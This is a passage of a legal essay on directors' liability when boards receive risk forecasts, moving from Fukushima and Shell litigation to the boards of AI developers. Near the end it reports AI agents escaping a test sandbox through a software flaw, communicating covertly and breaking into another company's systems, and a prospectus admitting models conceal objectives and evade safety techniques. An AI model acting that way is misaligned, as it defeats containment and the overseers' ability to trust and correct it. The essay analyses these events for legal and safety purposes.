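After prosecutors declined to charge anyone at TEPCO, a citizens' panel, which in Japan can overrule them, voted twice to charge Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto with professional negligence causing death and injury. The case covered 44 patients who died after the evacuation and 13 people hurt at the plant. A court-appointed lawyer prosecuted it, and the Tokyo courts acquitted the three men in 2019 and 2023. The criminal law scholar Maeda (2023), in *東電原発事故刑事控訴審*, took the prosecutors' initial refusal as a sign that the case was borderline.

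The Supreme Court made the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final on 5 March 2025. It saw nothing unreasonable in the finding that the assessment would not have made the executives recognise a "realistic possibility" of a wave above 10 metres. Maeda (2025), in *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, explains that the prosecution argued only that TEPCO should have stopped the reactors, not that walls or other works would have been finished in time. The courts therefore required a high degree of foreseeability. Three months later the High Court applied much the same test to the shareholders' claim, although that claim concerned watertight doors.

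Justice Kusano agreed with the acquittals but wrote separately that the executives might have had a duty to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government. He thought their failure to do so could perhaps have been treated as the criminal negligence that caused the accident, though nobody had brought that charge. Reporting a forecast costs almost nothing compared with closing a power station, and a director can do it without deciding whether the forecast is right.

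On 17 June 2022, less than a month before the District Court's judgment, the Supreme Court held by three votes to one that the state was not liable to evacuees for failing to make TEPCO act. According to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, the majority called the wave calculation reasonable. But the assessment assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.2, and the 2011 earthquake was 9.1. A seawall built for the smaller earthquake would probably not have kept the water out, so the accident might well have happened anyway.

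Justice Miura dissented. According to Kaido (2022), one of the shareholders' lawyers, in *原発をめぐる裁判の現状と函館市大間原発差し止め訴訟の課題*, Miura found the assessment reliable and thought the state should have required watertight buildings as well as a wall. A few weeks later, the District Court took a similar view of watertight doors. Lower courts have followed the majority in cases against the state, most recently in Osaka in September 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

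### How good must a forecast be?

The four rulings concern the same forecast, but the courts asked different things of it.

| Ruling | What the forecast had to show | Precaution the court considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, June 2022 (state) | Not decisive | A seawall built to the forecast | State not liable, since the wall would probably have failed |
| District Court, July 2022 (directors) | Scientific credibility, judged by who made it and how | Watertight buildings and rooms | Four directors liable |
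| Supreme Court, March 2025 (criminal) | A realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres, proved beyond reasonable doubt | Shutdown | Acquittals final |
| High Court, June 2025 (directors) | Enough reliability to justify closing the plant to those who would bear the cost | Shutdown | No directors liable |

None of the courts required certainty or a forecast that matched the event. Much of the disagreement is about the precaution. The Hand formula, under which it is negligent to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm, gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

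The expected loss was about 27 billion yen a year, assuming that the harm was the District Court's 13.3 trillion yen, that the chance of an earthquake off Fukushima was 6 percent in 30 years (about 0.2 percent a year), and that every such earthquake flooded the plant. This is an upper estimate, because many such earthquakes would have produced smaller waves. In 2004, TEPCO's consultants calculated that the yearly chance of a 10-metre wave at reactor 4 was just under one in 100,000. They raised it to just under one in 10,000 in a study that TEPCO received after the disaster. The last column uses an invented price of 50 billion yen for watertight doors.

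| Yearly chance of flooding | Expected loss a year | Years for the doors to pay for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 percent (2002 assessment, upper estimate) | 27 billion yen | About 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 (study received in 2011) | 1.3 billion yen | About 38 |
| 1 in 100,000 (2004 study) | 0.13 billion yen | About 375 |

The two plants generated roughly 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so replacing them with thermal power would have cost more than 400 billion yen a year in fuel alone. The formula does not justify a shutdown on any of these estimates, even if the harm is the 23.4 trillion yen that the shareholders claimed on appeal. It easily justifies the doors on the first estimate but probably not on the last. These sums leave out deaths and lost communities, but the harm would have to be about fifteen times larger before the highest estimate justified a shutdown.

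The High Court therefore made the shareholders' task close to impossible by asking whether the forecast justified a shutdown. Its reasoning that directors must either close the plant or do nothing is also hard to accept. At 0.2 percent a year, the risk over two years of work on the doors comes to about 0.4 percent, and a careful director could think that tolerable for two years but not for the remaining life of the plant. Directors of an AI developer would likewise benefit if a court asked whether a forecast justified halting development, when the cheaper option was another round of tests.

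### Does a study count as a response?

The High Court stressed that Muto did not ignore the forecast. It found his decision reasonable because the assessment was six years old, the experts disagreed, and his own staff had told him that it lacked a clear basis. He also had the plan put to academics and other operators. None opposed it, although the seismologist who headed the government's earthquake committee warned that TEPCO would need positive evidence to disregard the assessment.

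The District Court objected to what TEPCO failed to do while it waited for the study. The staff's August paper supports that objection, because it proposed taking whatever measures were possible before the study ended. Nothing in the case suggests that commissioning a study was wrong in itself. A study is a weak response if it takes three years, nobody sets a date for deciding, and the company is no safer in the meantime. TEPCO's study was also unlikely to settle the question, since a few more years of research could add little to a record of three earthquakes in four centuries.

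Hamabe, a law professor at Aoyama Gakuin University, goes further and accuses the directors of seeking out expert opinions that would justify delay and save money. The High Court's findings don't quite support that, since Muto also had the plan presented to the assessment's strongest supporter. Hamabe's better argument is that the High Court excuses directors who know of a serious danger as long as it is not imminent. A rare catastrophe almost never looks imminent, so directors could wait indefinitely. He also thinks the District Court's approach would not deter boards from seeking profit, though he offers no evidence.

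Maeda's reading of the criminal case suggests a way to defend both the acquittals and the 2022 judgment against the directors. He argues that judges deciding negligence must weigh the value of the activity, the severity of the harm, how foreseeable it was and how much precaution the public expects, and that the answer can vary with the sanction. The same forecast could then be too weak to send an executive to prison but strong enough to make him pay damages. Maeda rejects the argument that nuclear plants must be absolutely safe, and he found the acquittals persuasive even alongside the 2022 judgment.

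He compares the case with a 2005 train derailment that killed 106 people. The Supreme Court rejected criminal liability for the railway's president in 2017, partly because the law did not require automatic brakes on curves and most other railways had not installed them there. The High Court likewise gave weight to the other power companies' acceptance of TEPCO's plan. Learned Hand would have given it less weight, since he held the tugboat owners liable even though others also lacked radios.

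Hamabe sees a parallel between the District Court's judgment and the Delaware ruling against Blue Bell's directors. The parallel is loose, because Blue Bell's board had no system for hearing about food safety, while TEPCO's engineers briefed Muto for an hour and a half. In Delaware, Muto would very probably win, because an exculpation clause would protect him from liability for carelessness and his request for a study is evidence of good faith. Katsumata and Shimizu, who heard of a 14-metre wave and asked nothing, are more exposed to liability, but one remark in a long meeting is weak evidence that they knowingly disregarded a duty.

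TEPCO's shareholders could also argue that the company was breaking positive law. A ministerial ordinance required operators to protect reactors against expected natural events, including tsunamis. Compliance therefore depended on whether TEPCO should have expected the wave, and the High Court held that directors who could not foresee the wave could not have known of a violation either. An AI developer's board would be in the same position under a safety statute that requires companies to guard against foreseeable risks.

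At the end of its judgment, the High Court wrote that directors of nuclear operators should from now on face a heavier duty that requires less concrete foreseeability, because earthquake science is unlikely ever to predict the size and date of a tsunami well. Prediction was just as difficult in 2008, so if that difficulty is a reason to act on weaker evidence, it was also a reason before the accident. The court did not explain why the heavier duty should apply only afterward.

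## Shell: a climate strategy challenged in court

ClientEarth, an environmental law charity with 27 shares in the oil company Shell, applied to the English High Court in 2023 to sue Shell's whole board over its climate strategy. Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth-v-Shell Plc*, refused permission in May after reading the written arguments. ClientEarth asked for a hearing, and in July Trower refused again in a second judgment of the same name. Shell broadly accepted the danger of climate change, and the dispute was over what its directors should do about it, whereas the Fukushima courts disagreed about whether a tsunami forecast was reliable enough to bind directors.

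ClientEarth's *Court fails to engage with key climate risk arguments* (2023) describes the suit as the world's first derivative action seeking to hold directors personally liable for mismanaging climate risk. But instead of damages, ClientEarth sought a declaration that the directors had breached their duties and an injunction ordering them to adopt a strategy that complied with those duties.

### A target for 2050 without a route to it

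In April 2021 Shell's directors published a plan to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, which they said was consistent with the Paris Agreement's goal of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. By 2030 Shell would halve the emissions from its operations and from the energy it bought to run them. But over 90 percent of its emissions came from customers using its products, and the directors set no limit on total emissions from that use before 2050. Their interim target was to cut carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of energy sold, by 20 percent by 2030.

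A company can meet an intensity target without cutting its emissions. If its intensity falls by 20 percent and it sells 25 percent more energy, its total emissions stay the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

ClientEarth said in its *Claimant's Skeleton Argument for Permission to Appeal* that four research organisations had independently concluded that Shell's plans would not meet its 2050 target. One of them calculated that Shell's total emissions would have to fall by 36 percent between 2019 and 2030 to match the International Energy Agency's net-zero pathway, but forecast that they would rise by 3 percent. Shell was also building 27 large oil and gas projects, holding 2.48 billion barrels, and expected to operate some of them for decades.

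ClientEarth argued that Shell's directors had themselves decided that net zero by 2050 was in the company's interests, and that no reasonable board with that aim could have chosen the means they did. It did not ask the court to choose a climate policy for Shell.

### The English duties and the permission stage

ClientEarth relied on two duties in the Companies Act 2006. One, in section 172, requires a director to act in the way he considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole. He must have regard to factors including the long-term consequences of his decisions and the company's impact on the environment. The test is subjective, so a director who honestly but unreasonably believes he is helping the company does not breach the duty. An irrational decision is only evidence that he may not have been honest.

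Section 174 requires directors to exercise reasonable care, skill and diligence. They must meet the standard of a reasonably diligent person doing the same job, and a director with special expertise must meet a higher one. For a business decision, the court asks whether it fell outside the range of decisions reasonably available at the time.

Carelessness can therefore be enough, as in Japan. Shareholders can bring a derivative claim for carelessness even if the director gained nothing from it, according to the Act's official notes, which Carnwath (2024) quotes in *ClientEarth v Shell*. In Delaware, an exculpation clause would usually defeat a damages claim for carelessness.

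The main obstacle in England is that a shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim. A judge first decides, normally on the shareholder's papers alone, whether there is a prima facie case, meaning one that would succeed if the other side gave no answer. The company has to respond, at a full permission hearing, only if the claim passes this stage, and ClientEarth's did not. The court must refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. It must also consider whether the shareholder is acting in good faith and the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter.

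### Why Trower refused

ClientEarth had argued that, for a company like Shell, the general duties implied six specific ones. These included a duty to base judgments about climate risk on "a reasonable consensus of scientific opinion" and a duty to give that risk appropriate weight. Trower rejected all six because the law lets directors decide how much weight to give each consideration. An English director therefore has no separate duty to follow a scientific consensus, though ignoring one may still be careless.

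Trower also gave very little weight to ClientEarth's main evidence, a long statement by one of its lawyers, Paul Benson, who said he had no expertise in climate science, economics or oil prices. Trower thought that a claim that eleven directors had all acted unreasonably needed expert support. Carnwath, a former Supreme Court justice, found this surprising. He wrote that lawyers routinely assemble the facts when someone challenges a public authority's decision, and that ClientEarth's case was about how the directors had made their decisions. His argument is convincing for the missing interim target, since anyone could see from Shell's own reports that there wasn't one, but less convincing for the claim that Shell's investments would make the 2050 target unreachable, which depends on models of energy demand.

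Trower's next reason is the most relevant to forecasts. He found no evidence of a "universally accepted methodology" by which Shell could achieve its reductions, so he saw no proper basis for saying that no reasonable board could have chosen its route. Carnwath replied that the lack of an agreed method did not answer ClientEarth's accusation, which was that the directors had no credible method at all. Carnwath is right on the logic. Even if ten routes might lead to a target and a board could reasonably choose any of them, it would still be unreasonable to choose a route that leads away from the target.

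Trower also held that ClientEarth had considered only one of the many factors directors must balance, and had not explained how they had got the overall balance wrong. Carnwath thought the directors had already struck that balance when they adopted the 2050 target. Trower's view seems better here, because directors can revise a target and must keep weighing it against profit, energy prices and demand as these change. But his view also lets a board announce an ambitious goal and then treat every failure to pursue it as a new balancing decision.

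ClientEarth's motive also counted against it. Trower accepted that it honestly believed the claim would benefit Shell, but he asked whether it would have sued without its own policy agenda, and inferred from its 27 shares that it would not. Carnwath objected that any shareholder who sues has a purpose of their own, and that what matters is whether the claim would directly benefit the company. If other judges follow Trower, safety campaigners who buy a few shares in an English company to sue its board over AI would face the same difficulty, unlike a pension fund with a large holding.

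Other shareholders mostly supported the board. The strategy won 88.4 percent of votes in 2021, and a progress report won 80 percent in 2022. Investors who backed ClientEarth's claim held about 0.17 percent of the shares.

Trower thought the injunction was too vague to enforce and saw no purpose in a declaration, since shareholders could express their views by voting. Carnwath agreed about the injunction but thought a declaration would have had a powerful effect, because the board would feel bound to change course if a court found it in breach.

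### The Dutch order

ClientEarth also accused the directors of not complying with a 2021 order from a court in The Hague requiring Shell to cut its emissions by a net 45 percent from 2019 levels by 2030. Trower held that English directors owe their company no separate duty to ensure that it obeys a foreign court. He added that the Dutch judges had left Shell free to decide how to comply.

In November 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal set aside the 45 percent order. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found insufficient scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual company should cut them. The environmental group that had won the order then appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

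### The appeal and the costs

In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors* (November 2023), Newey refused ClientEarth permission to appeal, which ended the case. He agreed with Trower on each point and found it hard to imagine that ClientEarth held its 27 shares as an investment. But his restatement of the test may help a later claimant. A shareholder cannot rely on a special duty to give climate risk appropriate weight, but can argue that directors "unreasonably failed" to do so and therefore breached the duty of care. He also noted that not every such claim will need expert evidence.

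ClientEarth also had to pay Shell's legal costs. A company that chooses to take part at the prima facie stage normally bears its own. Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc & Ors*, made an exception because the claim was bound to attract publicity, challenged the whole board's future strategy rather than past wrongdoing, and came from a tiny shareholder. He added that Shell's arguments had helped him reach his decision. ClientEarth had warned that such an order would stifle later suits against the boards of large companies. The order will probably discourage small claimants, who now risk paying a large company's lawyers even if their claim fails at the first step.

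### The Australian opinions

The Australian barristers Noel Hutley and Sebastian Hartford Davis had taken a stricter view of directors' duties. They wrote three opinions for the Centre for Policy Development, a think tank, which launched the first at a business roundtable in Melbourne, according to its *2016 Hutley Opinion on directors duties and climate change*. The opinions are legal advice and do not bind courts.

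*Climate Change and Directors' Duties* (Hutley and Hartford Davis, 2019) summarises the 2016 opinion on the duty of care and diligence in Australia's Corporations Act. The barristers reasoned that climate change poses foreseeable risks to many businesses, so careful directors should inform themselves, disclose the risks and take the steps they see fit, given the gravity of the harm, its probability and the burden of precautions, which are the three variables in the Hand formula. They thought directors who failed to consider climate risk could be liable, and that a negligence claim against a director who ignored it was probably only a matter of time.

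In 2019 they added that uncertainty about how governments would respond "will not excuse inaction". They proposed that boards ask how the business would fare if the world cut emissions quickly and how it would fare if the world did not, and plan for both. An AI developer's board could plan for two conflicting forecasts in the same way, without first deciding which to believe.

Hutley and Hartford Davis (2021) went further in *Climate Change and Directors' Duties*. They thought directors of listed companies in exposed industries could no longer safely assume that considering and disclosing the risk was enough, and that directors also had to take reasonable steps to see that the company acted, including on its own public targets. The barristers warned that a company that promises net zero without reasonable grounds may be misleading investors. A legal claim on that basis avoids much of the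 argument about business judgment, because the court asks what the company knew when it made the promise. AI developers that make public promises about safety could face similar claims.

The Shell rulings conflict with the 2021 opinion more than with the earlier opinions. ClientEarth wanted the court to hold directors to their own target, and the court refused. But Shell's board had considered climate change at length, so the case did not test whether directors who ignore a foreseeable danger breach their duty of care. An undated Australian textbook from the CAUL OER Collective reports that barristers, regulators and industry bodies broadly accept that directors must inform themselves about climate risk and respond proportionately, but that the courts had not yet tested that duty.

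Judges have been more cautious. In his lecture *Directors' duties and climate change*, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) recalls observing in 2019 that company law gives directors wide discretion over how to respond to climate change, so civil society should press them to cut emissions.

### When a forecast does not say what to do

TEPCO's engineers were unsure whether to believe the tsunami forecast, but they knew that if it was right, they had to keep the water out. Shell's directors accepted that climate change threatened the business, but they still had to work out how much oil to produce in 2030. AI developers may face both problems. Many researchers agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but disagree about how likely that is and what any one company should do. A developer could test for longer, release a model to fewer users, spend more on security or stop training larger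 models. It could also carry on, arguing that its rivals are less careful.

If shareholders in England sued an AI company's directors for choosing the wrong approach to safety, the directors would use Trower's reasoning, since there is no universally accepted method of making a powerful model safe. Carnwath's reply would still apply to a board with no credible plan.

Much would depend on what the forecast contained. If the safety staff's paper gives only the 5 percent figure, nearly any considered response is reasonable. If it adds that three more months of testing would cut the risk to 1 percent, directors who go ahead at once have rejected a specific precaution with a known benefit, and a court can compare that benefit with the cost of the delay. But directors who are given only a number should ask what would lower it, because the question is easy to ask and a board that never asks it looks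 careless.

The argument about less careful rivals has an equivalent in climate cases. Hutley and Hartford Davis describe a 2019 ruling in which an Australian court refused permission for a coal mine, partly because of its emissions. The court rejected the assumption that other mines would produce the same emissions anyway. That was a planning case, and it was under appeal when they wrote. A director accused of carelessness could make the argument more easily, because businesses ordinarily consider what competitors are likely to do when making decisions.

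### How far English-style duties protect decisions about AI

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the duty to act in the company's best interests in several countries whose company law derives from Britain's. It concludes that boards' decisions about adopting AI are "pretty watertight" against challenge under that duty, and cites ClientEarth's defeat as evidence. It suggests that in Britain a decision to replace workers with AI is probably safe if the minutes show that the board considered employees' interests "in even the most cursory fashion".

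The article recognises some exceptions. A court may apply an objective test if directors never considered the company's interests. A director may also be acting in bad faith if he withholds important information, such as a technology committee chair who knows that an audit found problems with an AI system and does not tell the board before it votes to expand the system's use. An executive who kept a forecast of catastrophe from the directors would be in a similar position. The article also notes that directors cannot treat unlawful conduct as in the company's interests, much as Delaware courts treat knowing lawbreaking as disloyal but leave business risk to the board.

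It expressly excludes companies that develop leading AI systems, and its remark about minutes concerns employees' interests under section 172, where the test is the director's own belief. Under section 174, a court would ask what a reasonably diligent director would have done with the forecast. If staff had warned of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, one line in the minutes would be poor evidence that a director had met that standard.

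## The forecasts in front of AI company boards

The staff paper with the 5 percent estimate is hypothetical, but by December 2026 directors of real frontier AI developers could read estimates published by hundreds of experts and public warnings from some of their own companies' executives and employees. OpenAI had also described how its models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. After a catastrophe, a plaintiff could use such material to show that a careful board would have seen the danger, as a negligence claim requires, or that the directors actually knew of it, as a Delaware oversight claim requires.

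### What expert panels estimate

Some of the highest recent numbers come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions several times and read each other's anonymous reasons between rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers from large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers.

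For each risk in their own field, the experts spread a probability across five levels of harm from 2025 to 2030. The top level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible like democracy. On average, they gave a 21.5 percent chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments added no new safeguards. They put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

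The forecasts depend heavily on the definition of catastrophe. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from false information that AI systems spread by accident at 12.8 percent. Such errors are unlikely to kill a million people, so the experts were probably thinking of financial or political harm. Saeri and colleagues also caution that the figures summarise beliefs and do not measure frequencies.

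The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, got much lower estimates when it asked about a far larger disaster. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the institute's panel, LEAP, which then had 339 experts. The panel answers regular rounds of questions, as do members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. In May and June 2026 the institute asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. It asked for separate estimates for slow AI progress to 2030, which would leave AI as a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI would match or surpass the best humans.

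The table gives the median expert answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The last column gives forecasts that four leading AI models made in September for the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| By the end of | Experts, slow progress | Experts, overall | Experts, rapid progress | Four AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
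| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 0.3 percent | 1 percent | 0.47 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent | 12.3 percent |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Directors of either company could get such a forecast from their own product for almost nothing, whereas the owners of the T.J. Hooper would have had to buy a radio. That makes it hard for the directors to plead that forecasts were out of reach.

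A plaintiff would quote the Delphi figure of 21.5 percent, and the directors would quote the LEAP figure of 0.3 percent. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions, since a loss of $100 billion is enough to count in the Delphi forecast, while the LEAP forecast requires more than 800 million deaths. The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the LEAP figure is a median.

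Forecasts were higher when LEAP asked about something less severe, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035. They most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks to cause it. Each of the 737 MAX crashes killed more than 50 people, so most of the experts and superforecasters already expect an AI-driven disaster on that scale.

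Neither panel tells a board what to do. When the Delphi experts answered again assuming that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", their estimate of the risk from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to about 12 percent. But the researchers deliberately left those efforts unspecified, so a director can't tell from the estimates which measures to order. The Delphi panel was clearer about who should act, rating developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all the risks.

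### What executives and employees have said

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a member of its board, has put a 10 to 25 percent chance on something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported it as a 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Civilisation can go badly wrong without humans going extinct, so Anthropic's lawyers could easily argue that the number has no fixed meaning.

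Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, which now also develops frontier AI, has called AI a fundamental risk to the existence of civilisation. Neither remark contains a probability or a date. For Alphabet, a plaintiff could start with a Google DeepMind paper on harms that might "permanently destroy humanity". Lawyers have already collected these statements in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which opened a suit against five AI companies in November 2026.

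A more useful warning for a board came in September 2026, when Amodei said that in six to twelve months an AI might be able to seize control of the whole internet by directing a swarm of agents, as Ortutay (2026) recalled in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. That forecast has a mechanism and a deadline, so directors can ask what the company would need to have in place by the following spring.

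Employees have been blunter. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making models behave as intended, supported him and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic team leader, said commercial pressure was one reason developers pressed ahead with a technology they thought could cause extinction. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports two higher estimates. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70 percent unless governments regulate or companies slow down together, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google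 DeepMind, put the risk at about 50 percent without giving a date.

The range is even wider outside the companies, so a litigant could find an expert witness to support almost any estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates ranging from less than 0.01 percent, by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Hubinger's estimate is the nearest public equivalent of the imaginary staff paper, since he is a senior insider and gave a time frame. He also said that current models pose little risk. He fears a future superintelligence that arises when AI systems help build increasingly capable successors. Directors could therefore accept his number and still approve the next model. They would find it harder to approve a strategy of automating AI research without discussing it, because he warned about that path.

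A resignation adds little to a forecast unless the person leaving names a specific failure. Digital Market Reports wrote in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early that month and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Complaints about culture are vague, and a Delaware judge would probably treat them as yellow flags. But directors may rely on experts only in good faith, and the lead author's resignation in protest gives them a reason to ask whether the safety reports are still sound.

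### What the companies disclose about their own products

With each major model, the leading developers publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and the tests it went through. The cards show whether the model has crossed one of the company's own thresholds, but seldom give a probability of disaster. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A system card covers one product, arrives close to a release decision and links a danger to a precaution. But the company is assessing its own model, and a reassuring card mostly helps the directors, who can say they relied on it.

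Anthropic gave a much broader warning in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the application to sell shares to the public that it filed on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, Ortutay reported, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

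Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. It warned that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that autonomous systems might cause large-scale harm without anyone's involvement. Nolan also highlights the company's admission that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company wrote that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline" as a result.

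That last warning is the most important one for directors. The oversight duty requires a reporting system that the board judges adequate, and Anthropic has said in writing that one of its main instruments may be getting worse. A board that kept receiving alignment scores would have trouble explaining why it never asked how far to trust them.

Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry. The plaintiffs in the November suit cited this passage. Insurers' refusal to sell cover is more a sign that they can't predict losses than a forecast of catastrophe, since they lack reliable data on past AI incidents, according to EconoFact. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much cover as it might need. The lack of cover is still serious for directors, because the company itself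 would have to bear any uninsured loss.

American securities law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign the registration statement, so they can't later say that nobody told them about existential risk. They could more plausibly argue that the passage gave them nothing to act on, since it contains no probability, date or precaution. Companies list risk factors so that investors cannot complain of concealment, and lawyers draft them with "could" and "may". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. He also reads the document as placing AI that improves itself at the centre of the business plan. If he is right about the plan, Hubinger's warning applies directly to a strategy the directors have signed.

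### The July escape and later incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one used only for research. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models, working as agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. They got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gives this account in its technical report on the incident and describes the break-in as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test. It had publicly admitted the intrusion by 22 July (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*).

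OpenAI also disclosed two earlier warning signs. In May its agents used Artifactory in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July they compromised the program and caused an outage. As with the Lion Air crash before the Ethiopian Airlines one, the same system had already misbehaved in a related way before the intrusion. In the door plug case, Judge Zurn required that a red flag point to the kind of harm that followed. That requirement would be easier to meet with these incidents than with any survey.

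A shareholder's claim would depend on who heard about what happened in May. If engineers kept it to themselves, the claim would be that the board had no system for learning of such events. If directors heard and did nothing, the claim would be that they ignored a red flag. After July, directors could no longer plead surprise, because OpenAI's own report contained a plan for tighter network controls, regular automated security testing, closer monitoring and a central incident team. OpenAI also concluded that the guardrails on its public products, which it had not applied to the test, would have identified the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

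The plaintiffs in the November suit list later incidents and cite press reports for each. They say AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The press attributed the first two to OpenAI's models and the other two to Anthropic's. The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI took days to discover the July escape and that companies were investigating thousands of similar events. These are allegations, but a court could find that boards had notice of a pattern even if some of them were false.

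All this was much less serious than the disasters the forecasters had in mind. An agent's escape shows that one safeguard can fail, but it is little evidence about the others. It is strong evidence in a suit over a second escape, fair evidence in a suit over an AI-led cyberattack, and weak evidence in a suit over an engineered virus.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Experts and trained forecasters have long disagreed about the risk of catastrophe. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The gap was much wider among 22 people whom the institute brought together because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group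 gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. Discussion barely changed either group's estimate.

The results also depend on who answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 percent for a version of the question answered by the audience at a Harvard event. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions were written from the point of view of people worried about AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

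In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's early results that year and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so a board cannot use their records to decide which group to believe about extinction.

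The LEAP panel has already had one similar surprise. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics (*Wave 2*, 2025). They gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, at least one by 2040. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, a 60 percent chance implies only about 7 percent by that date. One early success does not prove the panel wrong, but this is the second time it has erred by expecting too little progress, too late.

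The same panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2030 about twelve times higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. A director who has seen AI advance faster than forecast therefore has some reason to look to the table's figures for rapid progress. But forecasters who underestimate AI's progress may still overestimate the harm it will cause.

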